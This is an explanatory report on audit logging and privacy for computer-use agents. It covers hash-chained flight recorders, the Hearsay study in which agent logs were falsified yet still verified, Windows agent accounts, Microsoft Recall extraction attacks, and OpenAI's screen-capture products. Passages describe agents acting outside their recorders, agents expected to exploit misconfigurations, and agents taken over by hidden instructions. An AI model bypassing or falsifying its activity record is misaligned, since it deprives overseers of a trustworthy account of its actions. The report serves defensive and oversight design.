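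### Hiding and erasing the content

An employer that knows everything in a payload except the amount can find the amount by guessing it, hashing the resulting payload, and comparing that hash with the one in the event record. Encrypting the payload doesn't prevent this, because the event record is unencrypted and contains the hash of the plain text.

The remedy is a salt, a random number that the recorder adds to the content before hashing it: H(s_i ‖ m_i). A 16-byte salt has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try. Each entry needs its own salt, which the recorder has to keep secret along with the content and reveal with it when the user proves the entry. Without salts, an implementation of the Flight Recorder would let people guess amounts, names and yes-or-no answers and check the guesses against the hashes. Nobody could guess an entire screenshot, but someone who already had the same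 image file could confirm that the log contained it.

Keeping content separate from hashes also lets the owner erase content without breaking the chain. If the recorder encrypts each payload with a separate key, destroying that key makes the payload permanently unreadable. The payload's hash remains in the event record, so every later fingerprint still verifies. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a similar approach in a security gateway for agents, which responds to an erasure request by clearing the encrypted content and keeping the row in the log.

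The Flight Recorder derives each event's key from an epoch key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events and no others. But anyone who still has the epoch key can recompute a deleted event key. The developers therefore say that erasure requires destroying the epoch key or encrypting it again under a different key. Their formula derives the epoch key from a master secret and the epoch's number, so the operator would have to destroy the master secret too. An auditor who obtains the epoch key, for example by court order, can read all 100 events in that epoch, or two to three tasks at 40 steps per task. An independent random key for each event would avoid these problems. At 32 bytes per key, the keys for 200,000 events a year take up 6.4 MB, which is trivial next to the screenshots.

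Destroying a key on the laptop doesn't affect a backup of the key or the provider's copy of the screenshot. The log also keeps the time of the event and the name of the tool, and whether the erasure meets the legal right to erasure depends partly on what the remaining data reveals. A screenshot usually has one key, so if the user erases the message about the illness at the friend's request, the bank statement in the same picture is lost too.

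A user who wants to hide where the €164 came from can also destroy the same key and say that it was for the friend's sake. The chain verifies whether or not that is true. The recorder could add an entry recording who erased what and when, but the auditor would have to take the reason on trust. If the employer held a second copy of the key, it could prevent a dishonest erasure, but it could also refuse an honest one and read the message.

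### Intact but incomplete or false

A hash chain protects whatever the recorder writes, even if the record is false or incomplete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider, then made aider's software falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

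Records also lose content without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one action at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the software rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, records from 19 of 28 runs lacked actions that the model had requested and contained no sign of a gap. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

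Careful reading misses many alterations. The best of three AI models detected about half of the records that the researchers had altered and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, detected 37% of the altered records. Comparing the log with a second one was more effective. The second log was kept outside the agent's software and recorded the messages between the software and the model. In one set of runs, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms among 84 clean records.

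*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao, 2026) explains why stronger cryptography can't reveal an action missing from the log. In a hypothetical example, a company's agent has a signed, hash-chained log that passes every check and shows three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. If an agent could do something forbidden without changing any independent record, its log would look the same whether or not it did, so no test of the log could tell. Anchoring the log externally doesn't help, because the anchored log lacks the entry too.

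The *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the log. Kodathala ran into the same problem with two agents whose built-in tools remained switched on beside the gateway. The model used the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. A computer-use agent with command access has many ways around a recorder and may well find them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises organisations that test highly capable agents to expect the agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A recorder that runs under the agent's account, with files the agent can write to, is one such misconfiguration.

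The machine's owner can interfere even more easily. An employer that controls the recorder on its own laptops can switch it off for an hour, install a modified version, or delay an anchor until someone has edited the entries. The user can detect a late anchor by checking whether anchors appear at the agreed times, but would have trouble proving the other kinds of interference. The Flight Recorder's developers suggest running the part that handles the agent's tool calls in an enclave, so that an outsider could check that it was the published program, but they have not built this.

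A second record is the more practical safeguard, but it can create its own privacy problem. In a screen agent, the messages between the software and the model contain every screenshot, so a full second log would double the number of places where a thief could find the bank statement. Zhao recommends limiting the second record to the fields needed to settle the question. For the expense claim, the employer's expense site already has such a record, with the amount, time and account but nothing about the friend. If the agent's log has one claim that day and the site has two, someone should look into the extra claim, even if every fingerprint in the log is correct.

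## Windows agent accounts and the promised audit log

The operating system runs underneath an agent's software, so it can keep a record that the agent's software doesn't write. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been adding features to Windows that could make such a record useful. The main one is the agent workspace, where an agent can use programs and files in the background. The first agent to work there was Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through ordinary programs. Microsoft released both as experiments to Windows Insiders, people who volunteer to test early versions of Windows.

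### A separate account and desktop

According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent has its own Windows account and works in its own session, with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in another. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) adds that this is a standard account, without administrator rights. The arrangement caused a bug in the preview where a user who tried to shut down while Copilot was busy could get a warning that someone else was still using the PC.

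The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to every user, including other administrators. On a family computer, one parent can turn it on for everybody. On a company laptop, the IT department decides, and it can change the setting on many machines at once through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices.

Once the feature is on, an agent can request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, users could limit this access only by turning the whole feature off. A build from December 2025 added a settings page for each agent, where the user can choose to always allow access, never allow it, or be asked every time, which is the default. The choice seems to cover all six folders together, and an agent with access can change files as well as read them.

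### What the separate account achieves

Each entry in the Windows Security log includes an account name. If an agent works under the user's account, a reader can't tell from the log whether the user or the agent started a browser. If the agent has its own account, the entry has that account's name instead. A standard account also can't clear the Security log, so this record would be harder for an agent to destroy than a transcript in a folder it can write to.

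The separate desktop also protects the user's privacy. In the expense claim, the friend's message would appear on the user's desktop, while the agent's screenshots would show only the agent's desktop. The agent also wouldn't see the bank statement in the user's other window, so it could not have copied €164 from it. Few measures make a log more informative about the agent while also revealing less about the user.

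The shared folders undo some of this protection. If the user had downloaded the bank statement as a PDF, it would probably be in Downloads with the hotel receipt. An agent looking for the receipt could open the statement by mistake, and its screenshots would then show the user's payments. Pictures is just as revealing, because Windows saves many of the user's own screenshots there. The user could refuse access to the six folders and share one that contains only the receipt, since Microsoft says people can share files with an agent's account as they would with a relative or coworker.

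Agents can also open any folder that every account on the machine can open, such as the public profile. Families use that folder to exchange files, so an agent working for one member may come across another member's documents. The three consent choices apply only to the six personal folders.

Changes in shared folders are also harder to attribute. Windows doesn't normally log who changed a file unless an administrator has turned on auditing for it. If the user and the agent can both edit an expense spreadsheet, separate accounts alone won't show which of them changed a figure.

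Microsoft lets users watch an agent at work and take over at any time. It also promises, in *Preparing for what's next* (2025), that Windows will attribute all actions in the workspace to the agent's identity. Taken literally, that would include the user's own typing after a takeover. An employee could stop the agent at the amount field, type 164.00, hand back control and later blame the agent. Microsoft has not explained how its logs would show a takeover. They would need to record when control changed hands and who took it.

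The account may not help much outside the machine either, because the expense site would still receive only the user's login. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced an agent ID, distinct from the user's, for auditing everything an agent does. Microsoft also plans to connect agents to Entra, its directory of company accounts. An expense site that accepted this identity could record that the agent had filed the claim, but many sites recognise only the human customer.

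Agent accounts may also leave fewer traces than ordinary ones. On some company machines, their profile folders remain after the Copilot conversation ends. Microsoft lists this as a fault, which implies that Windows is supposed to remove the folders. Removing them is good for privacy, but it would destroy any log that the agent's software had saved there.

### Whether the principles fit together

Microsoft has published two lists of principles for agents on Windows. The shorter, better-known list has four items: separate accounts, limited privileges, software signed by a trusted source, and a design that protects privacy. The documentation version of Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* also uses this list. Only the longer list, which has six items and appears in *Experimental Agentic Features*, includes a tamper-evident log and a limit on administrators.

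That list requires agents to be able to produce logs of their activities, and adds that "Windows should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". This could mean that Windows keeps its own record and compares the agent's log with it. Investigators would then have a second record from outside the agent's software. In one set of tests by Dai and colleagues, this kind of record exposed nearly all the alterations. The requirement could also mean that Windows seals the log the agent provides, including any false entries. Microsoft also aims to make every agent action observable and distinguishable from the user's actions, which fits an independent record better.

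The list also says that administrators and system accounts "should not have special access to an agent other than the owner". SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* took this to mean that only the owner should have access to the agent. Yet in November 2025 Microsoft told IT administrators that they could use familiar account and event-log tools to observe what agents do.

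On a private laptop with a single user, this hardly matters, because the user is also the administrator and owns the machine. On a company laptop, whether it matters depends on who the "owner" is. Microsoft means the agent's owner, whom it describes as the one the agent acts for. For the expense claim, that sounds like the employee. But the employer owns the laptop, controls the administrator account and would issue the agent's Entra identity. If the company runs one agent for its whole finance department, the agent arguably acts for the company. In its announcement of new features for Agent 365, its control panel for companies' agents, Microsoft (2026) treats each agent's ownership as something IT departments have to track.

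If the employer counts as the owner, the principles are consistent, but the limit on administrators gives the employee no protection from the employer.

If the employee counts as the owner, the principles can still be consistent, as long as reading event logs is not "special access to an agent". There is a reasonable case that it isn't, because an entry showing that the agent's account started a browser at 10:02 gives the employer about as much information as a building's door log would. It doesn't contain the bank statement or the amount of the claim.

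However, administrators can make event logs much more detailed by having Windows record full command lines, and in November 2025 Microsoft was preparing to build in Sysmon, a monitoring tool that shows security teams more of what programs do. By default, administrators can read the Security log, but standard users can't. The IT department could therefore read Windows' own record of what the agent did on an employee's behalf, while an employee without administrator rights couldn't, which is close to the opposite of what the principle promises.

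It would also be hard to enforce. Microsoft relies on access control lists, the permissions attached to files and folders, to prevent unauthorised use. These lists keep one standard user out of another's files, but a Windows administrator can take ownership of a file and change its permissions. Microsoft has promised to defend the workspace's boundaries under its usual criteria for security fixes, which treat administrators as a trusted part of the system. Keeping an administrator out would take something stronger than a separate account, such as encryption with a key that the administrator can't obtain.

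All three principles could hold on a company laptop if Windows kept two logs. Administrators could read one that listed basic events, but reading the other, a fuller log with screenshots, would require the employee's key. The employer could check that nobody had altered the fuller log but would have to ask the employee to open it. An employee who had inflated a claim might refuse, and the employer would have to decide how to interpret the refusal.

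### What had shipped by late 2026

At its Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. A developer or IT department lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list from outside the agent. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two forms of isolation for the early preview. Process isolation restricts the agent's code but leaves it in the user's session. Session isolation gives the agent a separate account, desktop, clipboard and input devices, and Windows attributes everything in the container to the agent's identity.

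In its announcement, Microsoft promised that session isolation would bring "full auditability" but did not mention a tamper-evident log. Microsoft also planned to support only non-interactive sessions in the initial release. In Windows, these sessions usually have no visible desktop, so they would be of little use to an agent that works by looking at the screen.

MXC became generally available in October 2026. In the announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft wrote that Windows would "soon" use Entra to help distinguish agents' activity from users', and that IT teams would be able to monitor local agents through Agent 365. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Intune policies for managing the containers were also still to come.

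Microsoft has chosen a different form of attribution for coding agents. *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives an example in which the agent runs in the user's session and Windows can tag its processes as the agent's. A tag may identify the agent as well as a separate account would, but the agent remains on the user's desktop. If it can take screenshots, they could again capture the friend's message.

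At the Ignite conference in November, Microsoft announced more tools for finding, containing and investigating agents on employees' devices. Security teams will be able to restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee, which requires the system to distinguish the two. Intune can now look for agents on company machines and mark a machine with an unapproved agent as noncompliant, which blocks the machine's access to company data. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, notes that this Intune feature is a preview, as were nearly all the device-management features announced at the conference.

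In *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT*, Noureen (2026) also reports a preview of a hardware-backed check that a device's core protections are on. This check could help show that nobody had weakened the system that writes a log, but it would show nothing about the log itself.

| Feature or principle | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent workspace with its own desktop | Experimental preview as of December 2025 |
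| Microsoft Execution Containers | Generally available since October 2026 |
| Separate account and session in a container | Announced in June 2026, at first for non-interactive sessions |
| Entra identities to tell local agents from users | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |
| Finding local agents through Intune | Preview as of November 2026 |
| Tamper-evident audit log | Principle only |
| No special access for administrators | Principle only |

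Most of the new features give the employer a better view of agents, and none of them enforces the limit on administrators. The audit trail is likely to serve the employer too. InfoQ (2026) reported after Build that it would come from Defender and Purview, Microsoft's security and data governance products. In a company, mainly security and compliance staff use those products. They may get a very good record of what agents do, but that wouldn't give the employee a copy or a way to check whether the employer had changed it.

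Microsoft has not published a technical description of the tamper-evident log. It has not said whether the log would include screenshots, where and how long Windows would store it, or who could read it. It also has not said whether anyone outside the machine would hold a copy of the log's latest fingerprint. Without that outside copy, an administrator who could write to the log could change it undetected.

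## Microsoft Recall: a screen archive kept on the machine

Recall is a Windows feature that saves pictures of the screen as someone works, so that they can later search for something they saw. It is a memory aid rather than an agent log, but it is relevant here as the largest public test of keeping screen captures on the user's own machine. Security researchers have been attacking it since 2024, and Microsoft has rebuilt its defences once in response. An agent's session replay kept on a laptop is exposed to much the same attacks.

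Recall takes a picture of the screen, called a snapshot, every few seconds if the screen has changed. Software on the PC reads the text in each snapshot, so a search for "sofa" can bring up the shop page the user was looking at last month. If an agent works on the user's desktop, Recall will capture its work too. The feature runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models. According to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026), fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it in April 2026. OpenAI has since brought a comparable feature to the Mac, as Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* reports.

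### From announcement to release

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to ship it in June, switched on unless the user opted out. That version kept all its data on the laptop, but it stored text extracted from the screen in an unencrypted database file.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, tested what a thief could do with that file by infecting a machine with off-the-shelf data-stealing malware (quoted in Willison, 2024). By his account, Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to respond automatically, and by then the Recall data had been stolen. Alexander Hagenah, who works at the Swiss financial infrastructure company SIX Group, released a tool, TotalRecall, that extracted the data from the database.

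Microsoft withdrew the planned release in June 2024. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, it promised that Windows would decrypt snapshots only when the user signed in, and it limited Recall to Windows Insiders for the time being. Microsoft published a redesign that September, gave it to Insiders in November and released it to Copilot+ PC owners in April 2025.

### How the redesign works

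Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design, in which Recall saves nothing until the user turns it on. On a shared computer, each person decides whether to turn it on for their own account. Users can also remove Recall from Windows.

Recall encrypts each snapshot it saves with a separate key. The laptop's security chip protects the keys and ties them to the user's identity in Windows Hello, which signs users in by face, fingerprint or PIN. Only code inside an enclave can use the keys.

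Recall also converts text and images into vectors, lists of numbers that let it search by meaning. Since the vectors can reveal what was on the screen, Recall encrypts them too and runs every search inside the enclave.

The user has to sign in with Windows Hello to see anything in the archive. The enclave then decrypts what the user asked for and passes it to a background service, which sends it to the window that shows the timeline. Access expires after a while, and Recall limits how quickly a program can send requests. The background service runs as a protected process, which ordinary software has difficulty opening. The window runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft calls it "untrusted".

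Recall's sign-in is weaker than it sounds because it accepts a PIN. The user must register a face or fingerprint to set up Recall, but Microsoft allows a PIN afterwards in case the sensor breaks. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* and The Register's *Tested* (2025) both describe opening the archive from a second computer with remote-access software. When prompted for a face scan, The Register's tester typed the PIN instead. A partner who knows the PIN could do the same, and the makers of the Brave browser told The Register that this makes them worry about victims of domestic violence.

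The archive can also cover a long period, because by default Recall deletes old snapshots only when it fills its allotted space. That space is 25 GB on a laptop with a 256 GB disk and 150 GB on one with a 1 TB disk. If each snapshot took 100 KB, as assumed earlier for an agent's screenshots, 25 GB would hold 250,000 of them, more than the agent in that estimate took in a year.

### What the filters miss

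Recall's filter for sensitive information is on by default and looks for passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. When it finds one, Recall is supposed to skip the snapshot. Recall also ignores private browsing in supported browsers, and users can list apps and websites to leave out. The website filter applies only to the tab in use, so parts of a listed site can still appear in snapshots, for example in the browser's history.

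Journalists at two publications tested the sensitive-information filter on a range of cases. Tom's Hardware ran its test in December 2024, soon after Insiders got the redesign, and The Register published its own in August 2025.

| On the screen | Tester | Did Recall save the sensitive details? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment pages of two online shops | Tom's Hardware | No |
| Card number and password in Notepad | Tom's Hardware | Yes |
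| Loan form (PDF) with a Social Security number | Tom's Hardware | Yes |
| Home-made web form asking for a card number | Tom's Hardware | Yes |
| Home-made card form with "CC:" before the number | The Register | No |
| The same form without its payment wording | The Register | Yes |
| Text file with the words "username" and "password" | The Register | No |
| List of logins without those words | The Register | Yes |
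| Photo of a passport | The Register | No |
| The same photo, partly covered by a window | The Register | Yes |
| Bank page with account and routing numbers | The Register | No |
| Bank pages with the balance and a list of deposits | The Register | Yes |

The filter worked in two of Tom's Hardware's five cases, counting each shop separately. The cases show that the filter relies heavily on the words around a number, but they are too few to give a failure rate, and both testers chose some of them to make it fail. The filter caught a home-made card form only in the later test, so it may have improved, but the two tests used different forms.

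For the expense claim, these results suggest that Recall could well save the bank statement, as it saved the tester's list of deposits. It would probably also save the friend's message about an illness, because the filter doesn't check for that kind of information. If the statement showed an account number, Recall might skip the whole snapshot, including the form an investigator would want to see.

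Companies that connect Recall to Purview can have a single window removed from a snapshot while the rest stays. That could remove the statement, and the clue it holds, while keeping the form.

The makers of other programs can also protect their users, because Windows lets any program exclude its window from screen captures. According to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*, the messaging app Signal, the browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard have all added features that block Recall. If the friend's message arrived in an app that excludes its window, it would stay out of the archive even if the user had never thought about it. The exclusion applies to all screenshot software, so it should also keep the message out of an agent's screenshots.

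### What an employer's administrator can do

On a company laptop the employer is the owner, and Recall is absent unless an administrator allows it. GeekWire reports that in April 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's information security office urged its administrators to disable Recall, citing "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges".

An administrator who allows Recall can't turn on snapshot saving for an employee and, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators, can't view the snapshots either. The employee has to opt in and can stop saving at any time. On business editions of Windows, the administrator can limit the archive's size, choose how long Recall keeps snapshots (the shortest option is 30 days), and add apps and websites to the filters.

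In the European Economic Area, employees can also export their snapshots and share them with other programs if the employer permits it. The employee must start the export, sign in and supply a code before another program can read the files. An employee accused of inflating a claim could therefore produce the relevant snapshots, but the employer couldn't export them without the employee's help.

Microsoft's principles for Windows agents would be reconciled if the employer administered the machine while the employee held the key to the detailed record. Recall is fairly close to this arrangement, so Microsoft has at least shown that it can build and ship something like it.

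An administrator can't read the archive but can still delete it. If the employer withdraws permission for Recall or turns off saving by policy, Windows deletes the snapshots already stored. A company-wide policy change could therefore delete a snapshot that would have cleared an employee.

### Hagenah's finding in 2026

In March 2026 Hagenah reported a new problem to Microsoft, and in April published a tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, to demonstrate it. The program that displays the timeline receives decrypted pictures and text, and other software running under the same user account can get at them there. Hagenah didn't break the encryption and called the enclave "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

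The attack needs no administrator rights. Malware waits until the user opens Recall and signs in, then uses the access granted by that sign-in to copy the whole archive, including snapshots the user never looked at. According to Windows Central, the malware can keep this access long after the user has finished with Recall.

Hagenah also found that, without the user signing in, a program running under an ordinary account could retrieve the most recent snapshots, read some information about the database and delete the entire archive. Beaumont tested Recall separately that month and reported being able to read the database from an ordinary program without setting off any security alerts, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026).

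Microsoft closed Hagenah's case on 3 April. It replied that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". David Weston, a vice president for security at Microsoft, added that it involved no unauthorised access to data, and that the time limit on each sign-in and the limits on repeated requests reduce the harm malicious queries can do. According to iTnews, Hagenah's report to Microsoft did not cover the deletion, so the reply may not cover it either.

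### Two ideas of a security boundary

Microsoft and Hagenah largely agree on the facts. They disagree about where the protection ought to end.

Microsoft's criteria for security fixes define a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust. One boundary prevents a user from reading another user's files without authorisation. Another prevents code outside the enclave from accessing its contents unless the enclave has explicitly shared them. In Hagenah's attack, the enclave shares the data after a genuine sign-in and the malware runs as the user who signed in, so on this reading the attack crosses neither boundary.

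The criteria also list a boundary between programs that "unauthorized" programs must not cross. The attack appears to breach this boundary, but Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that Microsoft sees no vulnerability because Windows deliberately lets programs interact. Antivirus software relies on this interaction too.

"The vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early," Hagenah said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*. Hagenah argues that the boundary should extend to wherever the data goes, because someone will find a way to take readable snapshots as long as they reach a program that the user's other software can get into.

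Microsoft's position is consistent with its criteria, and it did say in its 2024 description that the display was untrusted. But in the same description it told users that the sign-in "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with them. Most people would take that as protection against an attack like Hagenah's, so Hagenah has the stronger argument about what Microsoft led users to expect.

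Hagenah told CSO Online that Microsoft could block this particular technique fairly easily by hardening the display program. A lasting fix would mean either displaying snapshots from a protected process or drawing them on the screen without letting the raw data out. Only the second would clearly satisfy both sides, because Microsoft's criteria class the current kind of protected process as an extra layer of defence, and Microsoft doesn't promise to fix ways around it.

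### The lesson for privacy

The redesign protects the stored archive well, even from a relative with a separate account who doesn't know the PIN. Recall is still vulnerable to software that runs as the signed-in user, as most malware on a personal laptop would.

Such malware could capture the screen without Recall, but only after it infected the machine. With Recall, it can also steal records of what the user viewed in the months before. An archive of agent screenshots would expose past activity in the same way, and encryption would protect it only until someone opened it to check what the agent had done. Storing less would reduce the loss whether or not the encryption worked.

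A computer-use agent can run as the signed-in user. If it had command access and hidden instructions on a web page took it over, it would have the same access as Hagenah's tool. An agent with its own Windows account would be separated from the owner by the boundary between users, which Microsoft does promise to defend. This protection is a stronger reason for separate accounts than neater event logs.

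The same weakness matters on an employer's laptop. Microsoft says administrators can't view snapshots, which is true of the tools it gives them. But an administrator can also install a program that runs in the employee's session, where the decrypted snapshots are available after the employee signs in. Few employers are likely to go that far, but the employee's privacy still depends partly on the employer's restraint.

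### The lesson for evidence

Recall encrypts snapshots with AES-256-GCM, which also detects changes to the encrypted data. Somebody without the key couldn't alter a snapshot of the expense form to show €140, because the altered snapshot would no longer decrypt. They could still delete the snapshot, and the encryption wouldn't reveal that it was missing. Hagenah warned that deletion without a sign-in could hamper forensic work for this reason.

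A snapshot can be missing for reasons other than a hostile program. The user can delete a single snapshot, a period of time or everything from one app, and Recall discards the oldest snapshots when space runs out. The filters may have skipped that moment, or the screen may have changed and changed back between two captures. Microsoft's description of the architecture mentions neither a log of deletions nor a fingerprint kept outside the machine, so an investigator may be unable to tell these cases apart.

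The snapshots that remain also don't show who acted. Recall stores the time, the window's title and how long each app was in use. A snapshot of the form with €164 in it would show that the amount was there at 10:02, but not who typed it.

This is acceptable in a memory aid, since people should be able to delete pictures of their own lives without giving a reason. An agent log built on the same storage would also need a list of the agent's actions, and anchored fingerprints that reveal when a picture is missing.

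### Project Pantheon

In October 2026 the site Windows Latest found an unlisted Microsoft app codenamed Project Pantheon, which Microsoft tested under the name Context Vault. *Microsoft is testing Project Pantheon for Windows 11* (Huculak, 2026) describes it as a searchable collection of web pages, files, screenshots, copied text, audio and video that the user has chosen to save. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* adds that users would have to install it from the Microsoft Store and that, unlike Recall, it takes no automatic screenshots.

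Microsoft hasn't announced the app or confirmed that it will replace Recall. It reportedly considered encryption, Windows Hello and controls on which apps could read the collection, but has confirmed none of these for a public release.

Letting the user choose what to save would keep out most of what makes Recall intrusive, such as a friend's message that pops up during an expense claim. But the collection would be less private than Recall's in another way, because the tested version can use AI models in the cloud and includes a connection through which outside AI tools, including Claude, could read what the user has saved. An agent might then see a saved bank statement that wasn't open on the screen.

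Such a collection would lack nearly all the evidence that a user had no reason to save at the time. The user in the expense claim might keep the hotel receipt and perhaps the confirmation page. But the agent filled in the form while the user was doing something else, so the collection would not show the wrong amount being entered or the bank statement it may have come from. If the user had typed the €164 themselves, they could save the receipt and leave out the form, and an investigator would find the same files as after an honest mistake.

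## OpenAI's consumer agents: screenshots, memories and deletion

Recall stores and processes its screenshots on the PC. OpenAI has sold three products that capture similar material, and all three have sent at least part of it to the company's servers. ChatGPT agent carried out tasks in a remote browser. Chronicle recorded activity on the user's Mac and turned it into notes that gave ChatGPT and Codex context on what the user had been working on. Its successor, Computer History, does the same and is the only one of the three still available.

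### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched Operator, a web-browsing agent, in 2025 and later merged it into ChatGPT agent. By September 2026 the company had withdrawn ChatGPT agent too and was sending users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still describes what happens to the screenshots.

The agent took screenshots only of the window in its virtual browser. As with a separate Windows desktop, the screenshots would not have shown the bank statement or the friend's message on the user's own screen. The user could still have exposed private material by connecting an email account or signing the agent in to a bank.

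When a site required a login, the agent paused and the user took control of the browser. The agent took no screenshots until the user handed control back, which kept the password out of the record. But the browser stayed signed in, so the next screenshot could show whatever was in the account.

The pause leaves the same gap in attribution as a takeover on Windows. If the user typed an amount during the pause, no screenshot would show it, and OpenAI's page doesn't mention recording when control passes between the user and the agent.

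Screenshots stay in the conversation history until the user deletes the chat, and OpenAI then removes them within 90 days. OpenAI says it usually removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them longer, as when a court ordered it to preserve deleted chats.

OpenAI probably chose the longer period so that it can investigate abuse, the first reason it lists for opening this material. An agent can place fraudulent orders or harass someone through a website, and the victim may not complain for weeks. If the period were shorter, a customer who had misused the agent could delete the chat, and the evidence would be more likely to disappear before anyone looked.

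A limited number of OpenAI staff and outside service providers may see the screenshots to investigate abuse and security incidents, answer a user's support request, handle legal matters or improve the models. The page is inconsistent about the last purpose, saying in one place that OpenAI may use the content unless the user has opted out and in another that users have to opt in. OpenAI logs each time someone opens user content, but the page offers users no way to see that log.

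Employers on a business plan could collect records of their employees' chats through the Compliance API. These records included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions or reasoning. An employer could have read the request to file a hotel claim, but the records would not have shown the agent entering €164 in the form.

ChatGPT Work has its own remote browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a separate sign-in form that passes the username and password to the browser without showing them to the model. This is safer than relying on the agent to stop taking screenshots at the right moment. However, the page gives no retention period for screenshots and only refers users to their general data settings, so it is unclear whether the 90-day limit still applies.

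### Chronicle

OpenAI announced Chronicle on 20 April 2026, as Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* (2026) reports. It was an optional preview for Mac users with a Pro subscription, which cost at least $100 a month. Codex used it to work out what a user meant by a vague request such as "fix this error".

A reader can use OpenAI's documentation, *Chronicle*, to trace a single screenshot through the system. Suppose Chronicle captured the screen while the expense form, the bank statement and the friend's message were all visible.

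1. Chronicle saved the picture in a temporary folder on the Mac.
2. From time to time it started a short Codex session to summarise recent activity. The session could receive selected pictures, text extracted from them, times and the paths of local files.
3. OpenAI processed this material on its servers. It said that it did not keep the pictures afterwards unless the law required it, and did not train models on them.
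4. Chronicle saved the resulting summary on the Mac as a plain-text file. It might have recorded that the user filed a hotel claim and read a message about a friend's illness.
5. Chronicle deleted the picture once it was more than six hours old.

OpenAI promised that last step only "while Chronicle is running", so a user who saw the friend's message and immediately switched Chronicle off may have left the picture on the disk for longer.

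The summary had no expiry date. When it was relevant to a later request, Codex could include it in the prompt, which sent it to OpenAI again. If the user's settings allowed, OpenAI could then train on the summary, including its description of the friend's message, even though it had ruled out training on the screenshot of that message.

Chronicle didn't encrypt its summaries, and OpenAI warned that other programs on the computer could read both the summaries and the temporary screenshots. A thief would have found hours of screenshots, compared with possibly months in Recall, but the summaries could go back to the day the user turned Chronicle on. Unlike with Recall, the thief wouldn't have had to wait for the user to sign in.

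OpenAI advised users to pause Chronicle before meetings or when viewing sensitive content. Users can do this before opening a bank statement, but not before an unexpected message pops up.

It also warned that Chronicle increased the risk of prompt injection. An agent normally encounters malicious instructions on pages it opens for a task, but Chronicle also exposed Codex to pages the user was reading for other reasons.

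Chronicle was never available in the EU, the UK or Switzerland, and OpenAI's documentation gives no reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* took the exclusion as a strong sign that OpenAI saw a conflict with European privacy law, particularly the rule against collecting more data than a purpose requires. This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

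### Computer History

Computer History replaced Chronicle on 13 August 2026. OpenAI describes it as "a rebuilt system rather than a rename" in documentation quoted in Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. The main change is that it takes no screenshots. It records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, as well as text that macOS makes available to accessibility tools such as screen readers.

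According to *Dear diary*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, Computer History can read window titles, blocks of text, image captions and the names of buttons the user clicks. It doesn't read photos, video or password fields that show dots. In tests by forensic researchers, two hours of ordinary use produced about 3,500 events, or roughly one every two seconds.

The change makes little difference to the friend. The record would leave out a photo of a hospital bed but could still include the message's text. Kaspersky points out that a disappearing message can survive this way without the sender knowing. Computer History also records text as the user types it, so it may capture a reply that the user deletes before sending.

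| | ChatGPT agent | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures | Screenshots of a remote browser | Screenshots of the Mac | Clicks, typing, app switches and on-screen text |
| Processed on OpenAI's servers | Screenshots | Selected screenshots and extracted text | Recorded events |
| Temporary record | None described | Screenshots on the Mac, for six hours while running | Events on the Mac, for up to 48 hours |
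| Lasting record | Chat and screenshots, with OpenAI | Unencrypted summaries on the Mac | Unencrypted summaries on the Mac |
| End of the lasting record | Within 90 days after the user deletes the chat | When the user deletes the file | When the user deletes the file |
| Status | Withdrawn by September 2026 | Replaced in August 2026 | Available on Macs |

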